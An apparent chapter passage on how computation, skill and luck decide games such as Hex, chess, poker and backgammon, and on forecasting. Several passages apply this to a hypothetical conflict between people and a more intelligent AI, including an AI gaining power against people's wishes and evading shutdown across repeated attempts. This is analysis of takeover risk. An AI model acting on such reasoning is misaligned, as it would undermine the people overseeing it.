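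*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength in Hex grows with computation. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. Jones trained about 200 neural networks using AlphaZero's self-play method, on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide, and played them against one another.

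On every board, the best networks followed the same S-shaped curve. With very little computation, they played at random. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until they played perfectly and the curve flattened. The table applies the Elo formula to that slope.

| Elo lead | Expected score | Computation needed for that lead in Hex |
|---|---|---|
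| 100 | 64% | 1.6 times the opponent's |
| 200 | 76% | 2.5 times |
| 400 | 91% | 6 times |
| 800 | 99% | 40 times |

In Hex, a player with twice the opponent's computation wins roughly two games in three. Jones notes that the result is almost the same in a much simpler game, where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A Hex program may in effect sample strategies and play the best one it finds, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

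Returns to computation diminish when measured in Elo points, since going from one unit to two adds about 150 points and going from two to three adds only 88. But they increase when measured by the odds of winning, because a tenfold increase in computation adds about 500 points, which improves the odds almost eighteenfold.

Larger boards leave more room for skill. Each extra cell of width adds about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play and multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Computation during training and computation during the game can also substitute for each other. A network trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search during the game to play equally well.

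More computation doesn't always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) report that strength rose steadily with network size in two board games, Connect Four and Pentago. In checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing seeds, networks improved up to a certain size and then got worse. They hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Neumann and Gros found that games of checkers and Oware tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings. The largest networks learned these common late positions better, and the more important early positions worse. So the gains from larger networks can stop because of a fault in the training as well as a limit in the game.

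Top chess programs show clear diminishing returns in Elo from extra time. In October 2021, Rebel's *time odds matches* set programs against copies of themselves that had twice as much time.

| Program and approximate rating | Gain from 1 to 2 seconds a move | Gain from 8 to 16 seconds | Draws at 1 v 2 seconds | Draws at 8 v 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (3,700) | 38 | 24 | 84% | 89% |
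| Stockfish 11 (3,500) | 88 | 54 | 65% | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 (3,200) | 112 | 64 | 58% | 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 (2,700) | 121 | 112 | 39% | 44% |

The 2021 post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows one program, Stockfish 8, over a much wider range. At about 17 million positions per move, it had a rating of 3,302. Halving the number of positions lowered its rating by only 14 points. The twelfth halving, to about 4,000 positions per move, lowered it by 335 points to 1,903, the level of a decent club player. The individual steps are noisy, but later halvings generally lowered the rating more than earlier ones.

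### Small gains, large leads

A program can gain almost nothing from its last doubling of computation and still beat people easily. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human. They passed that point in 2006, when Garry Kasparov's rating was 2,851. By the Elo formula, Stockfish 8 would score 92.5% against a player with that rating on half its full computing budget, and 93.1% on the full budget. Returns had diminished by the last doubling, but the score depends on the whole gap in skill between the players, and earlier doublings had already created most of it.

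Draws also hide part of the advantage. With two seconds a move against one, Stockfish 14 won about 13% of its games, lost under 3% and drew the rest. Fruit, with the same time advantage, won 48% and lost 13%. Excluding draws, the side with more time won 84% of the Stockfish games and 78% of the Fruit games. So when a game had a winner, the extra second helped Stockfish, the stronger program, at least as much as it helped Fruit, but far fewer of Stockfish's games had one.

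*Useful data*, published by Stockfish's developers, contains a more extreme case. Version 17 of the program played 35,840 pairs of games against version 14, with equal time and the colours swapped within each pair. Its lead was only 72 Elo points, an expected score of 60%, but it won 13,475 pairs, lost 131 and tied the other 22,234. If the two versions kept playing pairs until one won a pair, version 17 would win about 99 times in 100.

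The rule for drawn matches therefore matters a great deal. A champion who keeps the title after a draw is well protected against a slightly stronger challenger, but has hardly any protection if a playoff continues until somebody wins.

### The ceiling

Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, has only a few thousand possible positions, and even the theoretical agent AIXI could do no better than draw against a child who knows how to defend. Checkers has vastly more positions, but computer scientists proved in 2007 that it too is a draw with perfect play.

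Nobody has solved chess, but the evidence suggests that it too is a draw with perfect play. According to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, the vast majority of games between top programs end in draws, as do correspondence games in which people may use programs. Programs have also found ways for Black to equalise in openings that experts once considered dubious or even unplayable.

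Draws limit how high a player's rating can go. Suppose a program draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the other 10%. The perfect player scores 55%, which is a lead of only 35 points under the Elo formula. Extra computation could not increase that lead unless the perfect player learned to choose drawn positions that this opponent finds difficult.

Because so many games are drawn, Stockfish's developers also test progress from openings that already favour one side. Version 17 led version 14 by 164 points from these openings, instead of 72, with the same time limits. The developers estimate that, at these longer time limits, version 14 would need about 16 times as long to play as well as version 17. The newer program is much better at chess, but it has few opportunities to use that advantage from the normal starting position.

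Chess programs are still improving. The developers of Stockfish report that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points on version 18 and wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses. However, a participant in a March 2026 forum discussion, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that doubling a program's speed used to add about 70 points and now adds almost none at the top. It has proved possible to play chess at least 700 points above the best human level. How much better than the best program it is possible to play depends on the starting position.

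### A queen's head start

Strong chess players have long given weaker ones "odds" by removing some of their own pieces before the game. The handicap can be used to measure how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill.

An amateur rated about 1,100 played ten games against Stockfish 14, which started without its queen, and lost only one. In an even game, the Elo formula gives such a player about one chance in a million. The amateur tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, the amateur began with 39 points against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, so the extra queen would make up a larger share of the remaining material, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces with which to set traps.

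The amateur won about half of a few games in which Stockfish started without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, the amateur lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one. A rook usually stays in its corner during the opening, so Stockfish could win back the material before the missing rook mattered. The amateur concluded that a weak player with a large enough advantage in resources can beat an opponent of any intelligence.

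But Stockfish was poorly suited to this test, because it looks for the move that does best against perfect replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so this method does little to favor confusing positions over simple ones. A person who gives odds tries to keep the game complicated and waits for mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension, even if that means giving up another pawn or two.

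The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, built that approach into their software. Their first attempt used an ordinary network with a setting that makes the program avoid safe, drawish play. In March 2024 it lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara in fast games at knight odds, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. They then trained a network specially for games with missing pieces (Leela Chess Zero, *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, 2024). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, was surprised to lose to it at rook odds.

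| Pieces Leela gave up | Opponent | Thinking time | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | Rapid and blitz | Won 9½–4½ |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | An hour, plus 30 seconds a move | Lost 3½–4½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9½–4½ |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
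| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

The Jerusalem games took place in November 2025, with prize money and precautions against cheating. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), players had to play nearly perfectly to win. The website Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, and nobody who scored below 97% won at rook odds. Some players lost with 92%. They rarely made obvious blunders, but in positions that stayed complicated for hours, they eventually overlooked something.

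In Xiong's case, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, had offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead of the program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 games by titled players at the slower of the permitted speeds. Xiong was the only one to finish ahead, after being behind at the end of the first day. Others drew fairly easily by repeating moves, but draws didn't win the prize.

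An extra queen was enough for a weak amateur against Stockfish. Against Leela's queen-odds program, a person with the same odds needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz. Leela isn't better than Stockfish at ordinary chess, but it does better at odds because it is trained and configured to play against fallible opponents. The amateur's estimate of a queen's worth therefore depended partly on how poorly Stockfish exploits human weakness.

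But the amateur's general conclusion still holds. An odds version of Leela playing without its bishops and knights lost to someone who had played perhaps fifteen normal games, though that person needed about nine attempts. Once few pieces are left, even a beginner can check every threat.

### What material odds say about conflict

These results show that no fixed amount of extra resources makes up for a given gap in skill. The amount needed depends heavily on thinking time. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,900 in three-minute games against some of the world's top players, and at about 2,300 in the 90-minute games in Jerusalem. It also depends on how well the weaker side uses what it has. One grandmaster estimates that a knight is worth about a thousand rating points to a player near master level but perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old, because the child will probably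 lose a piece by accident anyway. Xiong found that practice against the particular opponent also helps.

If these findings carry over to a conflict between people and a much more intelligent AI, people would do best to keep things simple, take their time and give up some of their advantage to remove the AI's options. That would be difficult if the AI could set the pace. Many opponents in a real conflict would probably also be like Leela, since anyone planning to win from a weak position would study the other side's mistakes instead of assuming perfect replies.

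The chess results don't establish what advantage in a war would be equivalent to an extra queen. People could start with far more than a 30% advantage in material, since an AI that they discovered early would have no army and would depend on them for electricity and hardware. But in a war, unlike in chess, each side can build new forces, hide them, and persuade enemy forces to change sides, all of which would favour the more intelligent side. People could also use their own AI systems, including weaker ones that they trusted more, whereas the rules of Kaufman's challenge barred them from using a chess program.

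The journalist Timothy Lee, writing in Understanding AI, doubts that chess is a useful guide. He argues that its rules are simple and fixed and no information is hidden, so programs can always improve with more computing power and better algorithms, whereas most important tasks depend on knowledge that is scattered among many people and organisations or has to be acquired by trial and error. A reader of the essay answered that programs can't search chess to the end either, and rely on rules of thumb that people or networks learned from experience. That is right about how programs choose moves, but a chess program can keep producing such experience by playing against itself, because the rules specify exactly what each move does. No one can generate experience of an invasion or a new drug this way. Chess therefore gives a generous estimate of how far thinking alone can go, although a richer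 contest may also leave much more room for better play.

### Felten's argument about self-improvement

Ed Felten used the chess record to dispute I. J. Good's claim that a machine able to design machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. In a series of posts for Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, he pointed out that the ratings of chess programs, which he called the natural measure of chess skill, had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had grown exponentially.

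Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like this. Let $I$ be a machine's intelligence, and suppose that its skill as a designer, and so the rate at which it raises $I$, grows only with the logarithm of $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dT} = k\log I$$

After a long time $T$, the solution grows roughly as $T\log T$. To check this with $k=1$, let $I = T\log T$. Its growth rate is $\log T + 1$, while $\log I$ is $\log T + \log\log T$, and for large $T$, $\log T$ dominates both. Intelligence would grow steadily rather than explosively, increasing about fifteenfold between $T=100$ and $T=1{,}000$, compared with tenfold if growth were linear.

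Felten admits that "we can't know for sure" whether machine design resembles chess, but thinks it very plausible, because many computational problems show similar diminishing returns. Even if he is right about the logarithm, the equation contains a second assumption. It treats each point of design skill as adding a fixed amount of intelligence per year. A point might instead add a fixed percentage, in which case the equation becomes

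$$\frac{dI}{dT} = k\,I\log I$$

If we let $u = \log I$, this becomes $du/dT = ku$, so the logarithm of intelligence grows exponentially and intelligence itself grows faster than any ordinary exponential. This conclusion is the opposite of the earlier one, even though the returns to design skill diminish in the same way.

The history of chess programs fits steady percentage gains better than fixed gains. By Felten's own account, the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially, and the sixteenfold saving in time between Stockfish 14 and 17 is a recent example. But this doesn't establish the explosive equation either. More programmers joined in over the years, and they had ever faster computers for testing their ideas, so the percentage gains might have shrunk if the effort had stayed the same.

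Felten's objection to the word "unquestionably" is therefore valid, but his $T\log T$ forecast is only one possibility. The ratings measure how well programs play chess, and people designed nearly all of the improvements, so the ratings can't show how much faster a more intelligent designer would have made those improvements. Studies of AI systems doing AI research provide more direct evidence on that question.

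## Games with dice or hidden cards: how luck and skill combine

A beginner who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen will lose. The same beginner could beat a world champion at backgammon or poker in one evening, and nobody who knows the game would be very surprised. Dice and shuffled cards add luck to every round, but they don't remove the better player's average advantage. How often that advantage decides the result depends on its size, the amount of luck in each round and the number of rounds.

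### An edge and many rounds

A player's edge, written $\mu$, is the average gain per round over an opponent, before counting luck. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how widely the results of single rounds scatter around that average. Over $n$ independent rounds the edge adds up to $n\mu$, while the scatter of the total grows only to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because good and bad luck partly cancel. For large $n$ the total roughly follows a normal distribution, so the chance of being ahead is about

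$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than $z$ standard deviations above its average.

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards, shares up to five face-up cards with the others, and may bet any amount they have on the table. Players measure their results in units of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands. If the standard deviation is 80 big blinds per 100 hands, then over 10,000 hands, or 100 rounds of 100, $\mu\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ is $5 \times 10/80 = 0.625$, and the professional has a 73% chance of being ahead.

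| Hands played | Chance of being ahead with an edge of 5 | With an edge of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Because the number of rounds enters through its square root, doubling the edge helps as much as playing four times as many hands.

In a contest played once, $n$ is 1, so good and bad luck can't average out. A strong poker professional finishes ahead in only slightly more than half of single 100-hand sessions. To finish ahead in 90% of them, the professional would need an edge of about 103 big blinds per 100 hands, roughly twenty times the usual figure. Skill can decide a single contest only if the edge is large compared with the luck in that contest, as it is when Stockfish plays Carlsen.

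The formula also requires the rounds to be independent. Hands of poker nearly are, because the cards are shuffled before each one. The results of a hundred investments that all depend on the same interest rate are not independent, nor are those of a thousand copies of one AI acting on the same false belief. If the results of every pair of rounds have correlation $\rho$, the chance of being ahead cannot exceed $\Phi(\mu/(\sigma\sqrt{\rho}))$, however many rounds are played. For the professional above, a correlation of 0.01 between any two sets of 100 hands would limit the chance to 73%.

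### How much of a game is skill

Many countries ban or restrict games that depend mostly on chance, so courts have had to decide whether poker is one of them. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, proposed a way to settle it. They gave every player in a large set of results an Elo rating and measured how widely the ratings spread. In a game of pure chance, all players would have about the same rating. As a benchmark, they used more than four million chess games and replaced half the results, chosen at random, with random ones.

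| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Chance that a player one standard deviation better wins | Matches before that player leads with 75% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Chess with half the results random | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 23 | 53% | 105 |

By this measure, poker involves about as much skill as chess would if a coin toss decided three out of every four games. A chess player at the 99th percentile beats one at the 1st percentile 99% of the time. In two-player poker, a player at the 99th percentile beats one at the 1st percentile 67% of the time.

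These figures depend on who plays as well as on the game. If everyone played poker about equally badly, their ratings would be close together even though a perfect player might beat all of them easily. The narrow spread therefore shows that luck decides most matches between ordinary players, but it does not rule out a large advantage for a much better player. The figures also depend on what counts as one match. Duersch and colleagues used small online tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee, which ended when one player had all the chips.

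Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance*, used a different unit of analysis and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They used a year of records from an online poker site, covering more than 600,000 accounts, to check whether players who did well in the first six months also did well in the next six. They did, but not nearly as well as their early results suggested. The top tenth won 33 big blinds per 100 hands in the first period, and those of them who kept playing won 5 in the second. Most of their apparent advantage over an average player had been luck.

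Potter van Loon and colleagues then ranked players by a measure that accounts for how many hands each had played and how much their results varied. Players in the top tenth were there again 21% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance, and fell to the bottom tenth 5% of the time. In simulations that drew hands from the records of the best and worst 1%, the better player was behind after 100 hands in 43% of cases, after 1,000 in 29% and after 10,000 in 4%.

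The two groups differed by 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands. The edge formula reproduces all three percentages if the difference between their results had a standard deviation of about 121. That implies about 86 for each player, so the 80 assumed above is realistic.

In these simulations, skill began to outweigh chance after about 1,500 hands, which take 19 to 25 hours at one online table. Comparing the best and worst tenths of players, instead of hundredths, raised the threshold to about 6,500 hands. This is compatible with the finding that poker is mostly chance, because results go from mostly luck in one $3.50 tournament to mostly skill over a year of full-time play. A court therefore has to specify how much play it is judging.

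### Play that nobody can exploit

Hidden cards create a problem that dice don't, because a player's bets reveal something about their cards, and a good player can use bets to mislead. Suppose Anna and Ben reach the last bet with $100 in the pot. Anna holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, Ben holds something in between, and Anna may bet $100. Ben can safely fold whenever she bets if she never bluffs, but he may do better to call every time if she bluffs with every worthless hand.

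Ben risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus Anna's bet. Calling and folding are equally good for him if exactly one in three of her bets is a bluff. When Anna bluffs, she risks $100 to win $100, so bluffing and giving up are equally good for her if Ben calls half the time. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. At this rate of bluffing, Anna wins an average of $100 per bet whatever Ben does. If he calls more often, the extra money she wins with strong hands equals the extra she loses on bluffs.

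The same idea extends to all of two-player poker, though the calculation becomes enormous. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of games and machine learning, describes the standard method, in which a program plays against itself and moves steadily closer to an equilibrium strategy, one that does no worse than tie, on average, against any opponent. If one player follows such a strategy exactly and the players take turns in each seat, even a superintelligence that keeps to the rules can at best break even on average.

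Equilibrium play also gives up some profit. Suppose Ben calls only 40% of the time. Each bluff then gains Anna $20 on average, so she should bluff with every worthless hand. But to be reasonably sure that Ben calls too rarely, she needs to see his response to about 270 bets, as with the 60% coin. If Ben notices the change and starts calling every time, each bluff loses her $100.

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A player who makes a move that no equilibrium strategy would make loses money even to an opponent who isn't looking for errors. A player who makes reasonable moves in the wrong proportions, as Ben does, loses nothing to an equilibrium player but can lose a lot to someone who has studied the pattern. The first kind is common in a game as complicated as poker, so a near-equilibrium program usually wins without knowing anything about its opponent. To win more,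 it needs data about that opponent. For an undergraduate thesis, Li (2026) built a poker program meant to shift between safe play and exploitation as evidence comes in. The commercial poker tutor GTO Wizard offers something similar to human students, who can enter an opponent's habitual mistakes and practise exploiting them (Pitt 2026, *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver*).

The guarantee holds for two players when one's loss is the other's gain. It fails with three or more players, because two of them can hurt a third by how they play against each other, even without agreeing to. Most struggles over power have more than two sides, and the sides can also gain or lose together.

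### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017 against four specialists: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The match lasted 20 days and, according to IBTimes UK's *How AI Tools Are Quietly Changing Online Poker Strategy*, 120,000 hands. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, about three times the margin that strong professionals usually manage against weaker opponents.

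The organisers reduced the role of luck by dealing every hand twice. Whatever cards one professional held against Libratus, Libratus held against another professional in a separate room. A run of good cards therefore helped both sides equally, though the hands could still develop differently once the betting began.

In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalls that the professionals received a log of all the hands Libratus had held, whereas a poker player normally sees only a fraction of an opponent's cards. They studied the log and still lost. According to *Learning to Play*, Libratus analysed the bet sizes its opponents used most each day and worked out better replies to them. The professionals therefore had the data they needed to exploit the program's mistakes, but it made few large ones and was removing some of those.

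In 2019, Brown and Sandholm moved on to six-player poker with Pluribus, which they built with Facebook. It played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 that included Les and Kim. Each had won more than a million dollars at poker. No theorem guaranteed that Pluribus's method would work against five opponents, but it won by 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

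With a standard deviation of 80, the standard error over 10,000 hands would have been 8, and a margin of 4.8 could easily have been luck. Brown and Sandholm reduced the standard error with a statistical method called AIVAT. At each random event, such as the turn of a card, AIVAT estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than the average of all possible outcomes, and subtracts the difference from the score. It does the same for the program's own random choices between betting and checking. The corrections average zero, so they remove luck without favouring anyone. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, which makes one hand as informative as ten without it.

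Brown says that Libratus's win made people realise poker had a much higher skill ceiling than they had thought. The noise in poker results had helped to hide this from professional players. When a strong player wins by 5 big blinds per 100 hands and luck moves the result by 80, people can easily mistake the absence of anyone who wins by 15 for a limit of the game. Professionals now routinely train with similar programs. A person can recover part of a machine's advantage by studying its play beforehand, but not all of it, because nobody can memorise an equilibrium strategy for the whole game.

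### Programs and language models in 2026

GTO Wizard's program, which works out a near-equilibrium strategy as it plays, has become the standard opponent for testing other programs. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. In March 2026 Provost and colleagues had general language models play 5,000 hands each against it without poker software, and used AIVAT to correct for luck.

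| Opponent of GTO Wizard's program | Result in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136 |
| A player who folds or checks every time | −65 |
| Grok 4 | −60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 |
| Slumbot | −19 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much at poker as it would have by folding every hand. Play improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 in under three years, but GPT-5.3 still lost heavily, partly because it misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for two hearts. It was also predictable. When an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, it raised back only with its very best hands, so a clever opponent could tell what it held.

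Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) showed how much of this loss was avoidable. At each decision, its software classifies the situation by fixed features, such as hand strength and who has been betting, then gives the language model only the relevant advice from a library written by expert players and a short list of sensible actions. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands without this help and 5.7 with it, a better result than Slumbot's. The model got no extra training. Neither the model alone nor a simple program applying the expert rules played well. Much of the model's deficit came from failing to apply knowledge it already had, and a tool made up for that. Tools can do even more when they supply the equilibrium directly. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026), a language model that could consult an equilibrium-finding program won about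 60 chips from each of three weaker programs at a simpler form of hold'em, and lost only a few chips to programs that were close to equilibrium.

Language models differ widely in skill at poker. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 900,000 hands played among ten leading models from the start of the year. Each deck was dealt twice, with the seats swapped the second time. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini lost 95. Even so, GPT-5.2 won only 57% to 76% of its matches against each rival. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the ten at chess, lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands at poker. Skill at calculating when everything is visible evidently doesn't carry over automatically to a game with hidden cards.

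Newer models have been tried mainly in less controlled settings. A hobbyist's program built on GPT-6 Astra has repeatedly beaten the hardest setting of Balatro, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*. Balatro is a poker-like solo video game in which the early cards matter a great deal. The program's creator first wrote that it won "reliably", then withdrew the word. Viewers also spotted several blunders.

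Backgammon leaves much less room to outplay the best humans than poker did. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) describes the usual measure of skill, which is the average share of the stake a player loses to errors per decision, multiplied by 500. A score of 4 or less earns the title of grandmaster. Only two living people hold the higher title, which requires 2.5 or less, and experts regard anything below about 2 as superhuman. A score of 2.5 means losing 0.005 of the stake per decision. If a game contains 25 real decisions per player, someone who never made an error would beat a player with that score by an average of one-eighth of the stake per game. If results have a standard deviation of three stakes per game, the perfect player would be ahead only about 66% of the time after 100 games and about 91% of the time after 1,000.

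Strehl's program learned entirely by playing against itself. It chooses moves without looking ahead, yet it beats two well-known open-source programs that look one turn ahead. The developers of three other recent programs had tried the same kind of training, but progress stalled, so they trained their programs to copy an older program's evaluations instead. Strehl's network seemed to stall too, but another 500 million practice games made it measurably stronger.

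Skill shows far more clearly in games that hide information but involve little chance. In Stratego, which has no dice, two players arrange armies of pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. CHIP's *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026) reports that the program Ataraxos, which cost about $8,000 to train, played 20 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Twenty hands of poker would have shown almost nothing about skill, since even a player with Libratus's edge would be ahead barely more than half the time. Ataraxos couldn't see the ranks of Niemeijer's pieces, but it could infer a lot from how he moved them, and it could bluff.

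Generals.io, an online war game on a mostly hidden map, lies somewhere in between. The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) topped the official rankings for ten weeks in a row and won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever. The program is clearly the stronger player, but it still lost about one game in four.

### Choosing rounds, opponents and stakes

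Good poker players reduce the role of luck, most simply by playing more hands. Online professionals often play several tables at once, which lets them fit the 19 to 25 hours of play in Potter van Loon's estimate into one or two sessions. Splitting one large bet into many small ones also reduces the role of luck. A player who wins 55% of even-money bets comes out ahead 55% of the time by staking everything on one bet, but about 84% of the time by spreading the same money over 101 equal bets.

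Players can increase their edge by choosing weak opponents. In chess, where organisers and players mostly look for even games, Duersch and colleagues found that the average gap between opponents was 0.66 standard deviations of the ratings. In two-player poker it was 1.32, because players look for the worst opponent they can find. Stronger players more often use tracking software or buy records of other people's games to help them do this.

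The Game Arena results show how much the choice of opponent matters. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine rivals, but it finished third in total winnings because it took so much from the weakest players. It beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches. Large wins against weak players are as good as narrow wins against everyone when the contest is for money, but they would be nearly useless in a knockout tournament.

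A skilled player also gains by leaving tables where they have no edge. Suppose someone plays 5,000 hands at a table where their edge is 10 big blinds per 100 hands and 5,000 at a table where it is −2. If the standard deviation is 80 big blinds per 100 hands, they have a 69% chance of finishing ahead. Skipping the second table raises that chance to 81%, even though they play half as many hands. Fees can also turn a winning game into a losing one. The site that Potter van Loon and colleagues studied took an average of 6.6 big blinds per 100 hands from each player. Anyone who paid that much and had an edge of 5 before fees lost money on average, and playing more hands made an overall loss more likely. Only 32% of accounts finished the year ahead.

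Most of these remedies work only if others allow them. Someone has to keep offering bets, weak opponents have to keep showing up, and the player has to be free to leave. A country under attack can't wait for a weaker enemy, and an enemy that has seen a trick work once may not agree to fight again on the same terms.

### Gambler's ruin

The edge formula counts a player as ahead if the total is positive at the end, even if they were deep in debt along the way. Real players run out of money. If someone with a bankroll of $B$ big blinds never changes stakes and never withdraws their winnings, the chance that they eventually go broke is about

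$$e^{-2\mu B/\sigma^2}$$

The professional with an edge of 5 and a standard deviation of 80 has a 21% chance of going broke with a bankroll of 1,000 big blinds, and nearly all of that risk falls within the first 100,000 hands. The 98% chance of being ahead by then applies only to a player with unlimited credit. Doubling the bankroll to 2,000, or halving the stakes, cuts the risk to about 4%. A player who starts with 100 big blinds, the usual amount to bring to a single table, goes broke about 86% of the time despite being better than their opponents.

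Budget limits affect the records of online poker. In the second half of the year, players who played fewer than 100 hands lost an average of 80 big blinds per 100 hands, while everyone else lost about 5. Potter van Loon and colleagues explain that a bad run can force a player to stop, which leaves a terrible average on record, whereas a player on a good run usually continues until the average stabilizes.

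Smaller stakes don't change the chance of being ahead after a given number of rounds, because they shrink the average gain and the spread of results in the same proportion. They help a player keep enough money to play those rounds, as Kelly's rule does by cutting the stakes after every loss.

Stakes matter most when the more skilled side has less money. For example, a player with $20 might win 55% of even-money bets against a rival with $100, with play continuing until one of them has all the money.

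| Size of each bet | Chance that the better player takes everything |
|---|---|
| $1 | 98% |
| $4 | 63% |
| $20 | 26% |

The skill is the same in every row. The rival's fivefold advantage in money hardly matters when bets are small, but it outweighs the better player's edge when they are large. The richer but less skilled side should therefore try to force a few large, decisive rounds, while the more skilled side should seek many small ones and avoid any loss it can't absorb.

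An AI that set out to gain power against people's wishes would start with fewer resources than they have, and it might not be able to keep its bets small. If people shut it down the first time they catch it, one loss would ruin it, whatever it had won before. Repeated attempts would then work against the AI, even if it were the more skilled side. With a 90% chance of escaping notice on each attempt, it would get through ten independent attempts only about 35% of the time.

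## Forecasting tournaments and markets

A poker player knows how many aces are in the deck and can calculate the odds of drawing one. Someone forecasting an election or a war has to estimate the odds, as well as cope with luck. Forecasting tournaments test how well people and machines do this by asking them many questions with definite answers and deadlines, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and comparing their forecasts with what happened.

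### The Brier score and the human limit

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it happens and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if it doesn't. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

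Suppose an event has probability $p$ given everything a forecaster could know at the time, and the forecaster says $f$. The score to expect is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the irreducible error, and $(f-p)^2$ is the error the forecaster adds. If the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who says 80% averages 0.22. But nobody knows $p$ for an election, so nobody can split a real score this way. A score of 0.1 might be very good on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so tournaments compare forecasters on the same questions or adjust for difficulty.

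The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In terms of the formula, they think trained people have already made $(f-p)^2$ so small that almost all their remaining error is irreducible. They expect machines to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, and think superhuman speed is irrelevant to most of the others. The prediction applies particularly to teams of people, and even more to teams with simple automated tools. They admit that it needs to be more precise, because they haven't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, for example saying 90% about events that happen only 80% of the time.

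### Tests against the best human forecasters

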